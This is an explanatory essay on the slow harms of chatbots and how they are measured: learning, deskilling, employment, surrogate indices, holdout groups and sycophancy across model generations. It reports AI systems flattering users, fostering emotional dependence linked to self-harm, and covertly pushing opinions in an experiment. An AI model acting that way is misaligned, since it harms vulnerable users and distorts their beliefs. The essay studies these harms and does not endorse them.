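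Later trials were larger or followed people for longer. Kirk and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to models that they had tuned to act more or less eager for a relationship. After a month of use, they found signs of lasting attachment but no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Among those who used it, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average after four weeks, and the improvement was still there after eight. Symptoms changed much less among people on a waiting list, but those people knew they weren't being treated, which tends to make a treatment look better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that months of emotional conversation with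 a machine must do harm.

These trials can detect an average change within one or two months, but they are much too small to detect a crisis that affects one user in 10,000.

### Lost learning and lost skill

A pupil who relies on a model may fail to learn the material, and this can show on the same day. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, the pupils practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

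With the plain chatbot, pupils did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than those who had no AI. The version with hints raised practice results by 127% and did not significantly lower exam results. So the harm appeared within one lesson, and the researchers found a likely remedy in the same experiment. But the paper appeared in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model twice, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

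Professionals can show the same effect. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The sample is small, and because the quiz came minutes after the task, it is unclear whether the group with AI access would have caught up with practice.

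Schools and universities care more about what students know at the end of a course, which takes a term to find out. Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 instructors at a US university (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, 2026). Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

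The trial had only 30 instructors, so a few unusual classes could shift the result considerably. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of learning, since they usually mix exams with coursework and depend on how each instructor marks. But the trial assigned access to AI at random, so who chose to use it probably doesn't explain the finding. A term lasts about four months, long enough for OpenAI to release two more models.

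Losing an existing skill should take longer. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors then did some examinations with the system and some without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

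Doctors had found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and found one in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and sex did not remove this drop. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed over those months. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The system was also a specialised image detector, so the result applies only loosely to people who write or program with a chatbot.

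Skills seem to have declined within three months, and the data were complete in March 2022, but the study appeared in August 2025. That is an onset latency of at most three months and a detection lag of 41 months. The delay came from the time researchers took to look for the harm, analyse it and publish.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Some slow harms that people fear may turn out to be small. One worry is that a chatbot with a hidden agenda could shift a whole population's opinions by nudging people too gently to notice over many conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

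After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. So when persuasion works, it seems to work quickly, and background repetition added little.

The result is limited to one type of policy, and exposure depended on how often people raised the subject. Someone who never asked about economics received almost no treatment, but the same would be true of real users. A chatbot that people consult about politics every day for two years might have a larger effect. At a constant rate of one point every eight weeks, the change after two years would be 13 points, but an eight-week trial doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing, level off or fade.

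### Employment: two readings after three years

For effects on jobs, the relevant exposure is to chatbots as a whole, and that exposure began when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Almost 33 months later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then tracked employment in each by age.

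Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak.

A company that is doing badly may cut young staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's jobs equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13% in relative terms. In a November 2025 update with two more months of data, the decline was 16%.

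The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has been looking at the whole labour market instead. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues used a government household survey to measure how far the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared. If sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i, their index is

½ Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(November 2022)|,

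which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. After 33 months, the mix had changed about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Some of the shift had started in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers found no discernible disruption.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a large change in a small group barely moves the index. Suppose that young people in the most exposed occupations make up 3% of all workers. If their employment falls by 16% and nobody replaces them, about 0.5% of all jobs disappear and the index rises by only about half a point. If companies hire older workers for the same occupations, the index may not rise at all. The index also covers only people in work, so it excludes graduates who never find a first job.

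The data differ too. Payroll records are detailed enough to follow 23-year-old programmers month by month, but they cover only employers that use one payroll company, ADP, and those employers aren't a random sample. The household survey is representative but includes few people of any one age in any one occupation.

Whether AI caused the decline among young workers is still disputed. Two other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same company doesn't rule out a shock that hit programmers in particular. But the Stanford researchers found a similar pattern after excluding computer occupations and technology companies, which weakens that explanation. The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause, because the decline starts soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies were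 using AI seriously.

In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2% on either pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked official records of both to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. An average over all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

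Harm to employment may have taken from several months to more than two years to begin, and the detection lag hasn't ended, since researchers haven't agreed that AI is the cause. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main model four times before the first Stanford paper appeared, with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. At today's cadence, it would have replaced the model about 15 times in the same period.

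### What fits inside 14, 90 and 270 days

Fourteen days is long enough to see abrupt changes in a model's manner, grief when a familiar model disappears, and failures of learning that an exam can reveal after one lesson. Detecting the learning failures that quickly requires a study that is ready to start on the day of release, and without one, the GPT-4 result took 16 months.

With 90 days, researchers could also measure average changes in mood and loneliness, covert persuasion of the kind tested so far, and perhaps the early loss of a practised skill. With 270 days, they could cover a full university term and the months of conversation that preceded most of the alleged cases of psychosis and suicide. That would probably still be too short to trace those cases to the model, as the Raines sued almost a year after their son first used ChatGPT. All three periods are too short to measure effects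 on employment.

This record makes harms seem to develop faster than they do. ChatGPT is four years old, so a harm that takes five years to develop can't have appeared in any of its users yet, and most of them started much more recently than 2022. Suppose that a harm takes three years on average, with the same risk every day, and that the number of new users has doubled each year for four years. The cases visible today would have appeared an average of about ten months after first use, because most of the slower cases wouldn't have happened yet.

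Epidemiologists met the same problem with AIDS. In 1986, Lui and colleagues estimated from cases after blood transfusions that the disease took about 4.5 years on average to develop, even after correcting for the missing slow cases. Later studies with longer follow-up put the average at around ten years. The table below is subject to the same bias. Its last column gives the shortest of the three periods in which the effect itself could form, excluding the time needed to detect it. A dash in the action column means no specific response is known.

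| Effect | Release or first use | First documented | Acted on | Successors meanwhile | Period that covers onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by updated GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 0 | 14 days |
| Grief at GPT-4o's first withdrawal | 7 August 2025 | Within days | August 2025 (model restored) | 0 | 14 days |
| Worse exam results after practice with GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2024 | Safer version tested in the same trial | 2 | 14 days |
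| Small opinion change from covert persuasion | Eight-week trial | November 2026 | — | About 1 in eight weeks at today's pace | 90 days |
| Doctors finding fewer adenomas without AI | End of 2021 | August 2025 | — | Not a general-purpose model | 90 days |
| Lower final grades with an AI tutor | One course | October 2026 | — | About 2 per term at today's pace | 270 days |
| Emotional reliance and self-harm linked to GPT-4o (cause disputed) | May 2024 | August 2024 (signs), August 2025 (first lawsuit) | By October 2025 (safer answers), February 2026 (retirement) | 1 by the first lawsuit, 3 by retirement | 270 days for many alleged cases |
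| Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations (cause disputed) | November 2022 | August 2025 | — | 4 | None |

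## Whether early signs can stand in for a long soak

A developer could release a model every two months and still make informed decisions if a few weeks of data were enough to forecast slow harms. An early measurement used in this way is called a surrogate outcome. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke risk. A developer might use the hours people spend with a chatbot, or what they write to it, to forecast how dependent on it they will be in nine months.

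### What more users can and can't do

Large AI companies can study far more people than medical researchers can. Suppose a harm normally affects one user in 10,000 each month, and a new model doubles the rate to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

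users in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two monthly rates. This comes to about 235,000. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, so OpenAI could fill both groups within an hour.

The calculation assumes that the higher rate already exists, so adding users does not help in the first month of a harm that takes six months to form.

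In theory, an enormous study could detect some slow harms from their few early cases. The four-stage harm in the earlier example takes about six months to develop and eventually reaches one user in 1,000. After 14 days, only 0.03% of those cases have appeared. To distinguish them from a background rate of one in 10,000 a month, researchers would need about eight billion people in each group, roughly the population of the world. By day 90, they would need only about 300,000 per group. A useful early sign therefore has to be something that comes before the harm, such as a change in behaviour.

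### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to turn several early signs into one forecast. Researchers need two sets of data. One is an experiment in which they know who received the treatment and what the early signs were, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The other, often from older records, contains the early signs and the late outcome, but needn't show who was treated. The estimate takes three steps:

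1. In the older records, work out how to predict the late outcome from the early signs and from background facts such as age.
2. Use that rule to predict the late outcome of each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

If Y is the late outcome, S the early signs and X the background facts, the index is the average Y among people in the older records with the same S and X, or E[Y | S, X]. In the simplest case, with random assignment and a linear rule, the estimated effect is

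γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the treatment's effect on one early sign, and each γ is the change in the late outcome associated with a one-unit change in that sign in the older records.

Suppose that in older records, the risk of dependence at month nine is 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra ten minutes of daily chatbot use in the first month, and 0.5 points higher for each fewer evening a week spent with friends. If a new model adds 20 minutes of daily use and cuts evenings with friends by 0.2 a week, the forecast increase in risk is 2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 percentage points.

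The forecast is reliable only under three assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that the two groups in the experiment differ only in the treatment, after adjusting for background facts. Random assignment ensures this.

Surrogacy means that once researchers know a person's early signs and background, knowing whether the person was treated doesn't help them predict the late outcome. It fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that the early signs don't capture. For example, smaller school classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. Surrogacy can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the signs and the outcome. This tends to make the forecast effect too large, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). For instance, loneliness might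 cause both heavy chatbot use and later depression. An AI model that reduced use would then prevent less depression than forecast.

Comparability means that the same early signs go with the same late outcome in both sets of data. This assumption fails when the link a developer found in earlier models no longer holds for the new one. Perhaps two hours of daily use predicted dependence on GPT-4o because people spent that time talking about their lives. A forecast based on GPT-4o would then be too high for a successor that people use for two hours a day to write software, and too low for a model that they become attached to in ten minutes a day. If a new model also causes harm in a way that none of the recorded signs reflects, surrogacy fails too.

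Athey and colleagues show that researchers can't test these assumptions with the two sets of data alone. They have to wait until late outcomes are available for people in the experiment.

### Nine years of employment from 18 months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index against the known long-term results of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, evaluators in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

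The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to forecast them. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early signs (employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters) relate to later employment. The table compares their forecasts with the effect measured so far, which a naive analyst might expect to last.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
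|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the naive forecast was almost twice the true effect, because much of the early gain later faded. The index was nearly right after one-sixth of the full wait. One-sixth of a nine-month soak would be about six weeks, which would fit between two OpenAI releases. But that proportion may not hold for another harm, and with only one quarter of data the index's estimate was far too low.

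The good result is also less secure than it looks. When the researchers tested the assumptions on held-out data, surrogacy seemed to hold after six quarters, but comparability didn't. Among people with the same early record, the later employment rate was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than elsewhere. The forecast was still accurate because this difference was small. Without assuming comparability, the researchers could say only that the effect lay between −7.6 and +19.4 percentage points, and without assuming surrogacy, between −18.6 and +12.4. Under either range, the programme might have reduced employment. These offices were also in one state and ran the same programme, so they probably differ less than two generations of AI models do.

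### What online platforms have learned

Online companies constantly have to judge long-term effects from short experiments. Most of their experiments last from a few days to three months, but they care about results over a quarter or a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time. Netflix would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index built from early data closely matched a treatment's measured effect on 18-month revenue.

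The known exceptions, where early signs were misleading, are closer to the harms people worry about with chatbots. Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Presumably they liked the material at first and then tired of it. A flattering chatbot might produce the same pattern, and a developer who looked only at the first month would count it as a success.

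Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same kind, and that it goes out of date. They also said the evidence is biased, because platforms usually stop experiments that are going badly and so have few long records of harmful changes. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within five days, so it never learned what effect months of use would have had. Nearly all of the platforms' experience also concerns use and revenue, which companies record automatically, while nobody routinely records users' skills or friendships.

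### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of users a company keeps on an older version of a product to compare its long-run effects with those of the new one. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms use such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users free of advertisements since 2013.

Google used a related design to study how people learn to ignore advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company tried to separate the effect of the current page from habits formed over months. One group saw a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while another saw the ordinary ones. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had seen before.

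The drawback was that the answer came only at the end. So each day the team also picked a new group of people who normally saw the ordinary ads and showed them the changed ads for that day only. This group and the long-exposed group saw the same kind of page, so any difference in their behavior showed how far habits had shifted by that day.

The shift followed roughly the same kind of curve in ten different experiments, starting fast and then levelling off:

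shift after time t = final shift × (1 − e^(−kt)).

An analyst who knows k can forecast the final shift from its first weeks. Sigerson and colleagues mention that changes to social media rankings reach about half of their long-term effect on daily use after a month, so the analyst could double the one-month figure. But a harm that builds up in stages barely grows at first and then speeds up, so fitting Google's curve to its first month would produce a forecast that is far too low.

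Google used what it learned to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. But each experiment contributed only one data point to its forecasting model, so the team had very little data by Google's standards.

### A holdout group for a chatbot

When a new model comes out, a developer could keep 250,000 randomly chosen people on the old one for nine months and give the new one to another 250,000. It would regularly ask both groups about their mood, work and friendships. At the end, everyone would use the same model for two weeks, as in Google's design. If the people who had used the new model for nine months still asked for help sooner than the other group, or wrote worse without help, the cause would be a lasting change in the people.

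At OpenAI's pace, the developer would release four more models during the study. If the people on the new model moved to each successor, the developer would measure the combined effect of five models. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of successive updates as an unsolved problem. If those people stayed on the first model, the developer would measure the effect of that model alone, but half a million people would fall several releases behind.

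Finding enough people to study isn't the main obstacle. Even studying every release for nine months would require only about 2.25 million people at a time, less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025.

Keeping the old model running and keeping people on it would be harder. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after 118 days, so a nine-month holdout would have required it to maintain servers and make safety fixes for about five more months. Participants could also open another account or try a rival's chatbot. Those who most wanted the newest model would probably leave first, making the two groups less alike.

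The ethical problem is most serious when the developer already knows that the old model is worse. In August 2025, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. Keeping a random group on GPT-4o would have meant knowingly giving some vulnerable people worse answers. OpenAI could have sent their sensitive conversations to GPT-5, as it later did for users of other models, but then it could not have compared the two models in the conversations that mattered most.

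Consent and an independent board with the power to stop the study would help protect participants, as they do in medical trials. Requiring consent would also make the group less typical, since people in crisis may be less likely to volunteer. Still, keeping a holdout group on the old model seems defensible when nobody knows which model is better for people over nine months, because everyone else is also taking an unknown risk with the new one.

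The main benefit of a holdout is that the developer can later check whether the signs it recorded in month one predicted the outcomes in month nine. It doesn't produce a verdict any sooner. The workshop participants broadly agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least some long experiments.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong sign

One of the clearest warnings about surrogate measures comes from the treatment of heart patients. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppress these extra beats, so doctors had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives.

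The FDA approved flecainide for a serious heart rhythm disorder in 1985. Two years later, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to study a different rhythm problem, extra heartbeats. They gave a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Judged by that early sign, the treatment worked. But in 1989 the researchers ended part of the trial early, the part testing flecainide and a second drug. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Of the 63 deaths, 43 were from the kind of rhythm disturbance that the drugs were supposed to prevent.

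The extra heartbeats predicted which patients were at risk, but suppressing them didn't remove the risk, and the drugs had a fatal effect that didn't show up in the early sign. The surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index therefore failed. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the early sign but worsens the outcome. Doctors still rely on blood pressure because long trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

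A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake. If many users write that the chatbot is their only friend, the developer can train it to discourage such remarks. The messages become rarer, but perhaps only because users who still feel that way have stopped saying so. Athey and colleagues compare this problem to teaching to the test. A good early reading is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially once a developer has trained the model to improve that reading. A bad reading can still be a sound reason to stop and investigate.

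### What AI developers measure

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT used software to look for emotional content in over three million ChatGPT conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for three months to see how their use changed. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that heavy users' conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names. Heavy users also ended up lonelier in the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial, so time spent using ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for an early sign. But the trial measured use and loneliness over the same period, so it can't show whether heavy use in the first month predicts loneliness in the ninth.

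OpenAI's weekly figures on psychosis, suicidal planning and attachment have a similar limitation, because the company did not report checking how the users were doing months later. It also warned that its methods would change, so future figures might not be comparable with these.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has used short notes to carry some signs of serious risk from one ChatGPT conversation to another, as described in its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In tests on simulated high-risk conversations, the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These results measure the model's answers rather than effects on users. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, so they would be of little use in a long study of users.

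In an Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues used software to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. Signs of emotional attachment appeared in one in 1,200 and signs of dependence in one in 2,500, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*.

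The researchers speak of "potential" because privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they usually couldn't see what happened next. In a few cases they could, because users told Claude they regretted sending messages it had drafted. Evidence of actual harm was generally more common in conversations with stronger signs such as attachment. This is a partial check on the signs, but the sign and the harm came from the same conversation.

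The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Developers should not rely on approval as a sign of benefit, because it would mislead them in these cases, much as it misled OpenAI with its flattering update.

Developers can also measure a model's behaviour directly. Anthropic found the situations in which Claude most often flattered people who asked for relationship advice, and used them to create training data. Opus 4.7 then flattered people in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6. The model improved, but nobody has shown how much this reduces dependence later.

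*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looked at signs and harms together in people with AI companions. Treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with harm 27 times, most often negative emotions, and sharing one's private life with it coincided with harm 26 times. The counts are small and don't show which came first, since someone may treat a chatbot as a companion because they already feel bad.

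None of these studies showed that an early sign predicts how the same people are doing many months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a lack of long-term studies on AI and mental health.

Even an early sign that predicted individual risk well could miss most of a harm. Suppose that 0.15% of users show strong attachment early on, and that 5% of them become seriously dependent within nine months, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Users with the sign would be fifty times as likely to become dependent, yet 93% of the people who became dependent would not have shown it. A new model could double dependence among users without the sign while the share of users showing it stayed the same.

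Outside researchers can't yet do the missing study with Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each received summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Each group got a separate random sample and no individual records. The system doesn't yet support research that follows people over time.

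A developer could use holdout groups to learn a surrogate index from experiments. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning one purely from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signs. With five signs and a new nine-month study starting every two months, the fifth study would end in month 17. Fast releases help because each one provides another comparison. But by month 17 the developer would have released eight successors to the first model, and would be using results from the first five studies to forecast the effects of its next release.

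## Whether evidence about one model holds for its successor

By the time a nine-month study of an OpenAI model ends, the company has released about four more models, so the result can only affect a decision about a later one. Some think the result is of little use by then because developers change their models so often. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that a finding about a chatbot's behaviour "quickly loses relevance". Others think the harm comes from something all the models share, such as training that rewards answers people like, so a new version changes little.

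Whether evidence about one model holds for its successor depends on what the study found. A measured rate, such as the share of answers that flatter the user, describes one model at one time, and a single update can make it wrong. A finding about how a harm arises may hold for much longer. If people approve of flattery and a developer trains its models to win approval, the next model will probably flatter people too, unless the developer changes the training. A study may also find that people or institutions have already changed, and a better chatbot doesn't undo those changes by itself.

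### How old the findings are when they appear

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured how far research lags behind the models. Iacono took 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and counted the days since the release of the newest model each had tested. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. It was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints.

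In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Only seven identified the exact model version used, so the tests in the other 33 are hard for anyone else to repeat.

The sample is small, and Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety rather than at random, so the figures describe those studies and not the whole field. Iacono also worked alone and finished the paper in two days, using GPT-5.6 to help find studies and do calculations.

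*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit covering 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, also found a lag. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch AI index described earlier, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give their test dates, so *Frontier Lag* had to estimate them. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave test dates and whose models had a score. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

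A capability gap between the model studied and the frontier matters less for evidence about slow harms than for claims about what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". If most people use a cheap model well below the frontier, a study of that model is the relevant one.

Iacono likewise warns against treating an old result as false. It remains evidence about the model the researchers tested, and the mistake is to assume it also holds for later models. Iacono expects claims about accuracy or rankings to go out of date fastest. Findings about trust, learning or how an organisation works often last longer, though they still depend partly on the model. This ordering seems sensible, but Iacono presents it as a proposal and hasn't tested it.

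### A result that changed within a year

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) provides one of the clearest examples of a finding that went out of date. The study involved 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and nearly every task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in the first half of 2025.

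Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

METR's paper on its first experiment said that future models might well speed up the same programmers on the same kind of work. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, a month after publishing the paper, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 programmers, from a wider variety of projects, took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

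Both ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures show.

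Better models were only part of the change. By late 2025, many programmers were using agents that carry out whole tasks, sometimes several at once, and had learned which work to give them. The experiments can't separate these causes. The 19% slowdown was a poor guide to AI-assisted programming by early 2026, when AI was probably making programmers faster.

Another finding from the first trial has held up better. The programmers misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, an error that reflects how people judge their own work as much as it reflects Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because of this error, METR is still cautious about programmers' own reports of large gains.

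Some participants in the follow-up had also become reluctant to work without AI, which a new model won't reverse. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. This doesn't show that they had lost any skill, but people who avoid working without AI will get less practice at doing so, whichever model they use next.

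### Flattery over several generations

Sycophancy has lasted much longer than the slowdown in programming. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had found by 2023 that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Sharma, Tong and colleagues then studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. Researchers have since run the same tests on several generations of models from one developer.

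In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave each model 589 excerpts from real conversations of 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. Each excerpt had up to about 20 messages. They asked the model to write the next reply and used GPT-5.1 to check the replies for 16 worrying or protective behaviours. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 969 opening messages, about a third of them real and the rest rewritten from real ones. They checked for nine behaviours that might make people too attached to a chatbot, including flattery, claims to have feelings and failure to say that it is an AI. They also tested some models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, which they have kept private.

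| OpenAI model | Sycophantic replies (Moore and colleagues) | Checks failed, opening messages (Huang and colleagues) | Checks failed, longer conversations (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | — | — |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 19.2% | 24.0% |

All of these models showed the behaviour, but at very different rates. GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, so a study of the earlier model would have given false reassurance. The failure rate on opening messages had halved by the release of GPT-6 Astra, 28 months after GPT-4o. In longer conversations, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o, but later models improved. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 Astra on the opening messages, which became public in May 2026, but the failure rate also fell on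 the private conversations, which suggests a real improvement.

Other developers' models showed different trends. Huang and colleagues found that the failure rate of xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, while three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 stayed close to 30%. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Small differences mean little, because a Gemini model did the scoring and the five people who checked a sample of the scores were Keough, three relatives and one other person, but the rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 is large enough to take seriously.

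A measured rate of harmful behaviour can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared results from August and early October 2025 for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered to programmers as a match for its chat model. In August it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. By early October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI had issued an updated GPT-5 on 3 October, which may explain the change. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user almost once per reply.

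Kirgis and colleagues point out that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 followed public criticism and lawsuits. When a study finds a harm, the developer may respond by reducing it, which makes the study's figures obsolete. But the cause of the flattery may remain. If people's approval still influences training, the developer has to work against flattery in every new model, and a lapse can bring it back, as happened with the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

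A behaviour can last for years without causing lasting harm. An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their view than against it.

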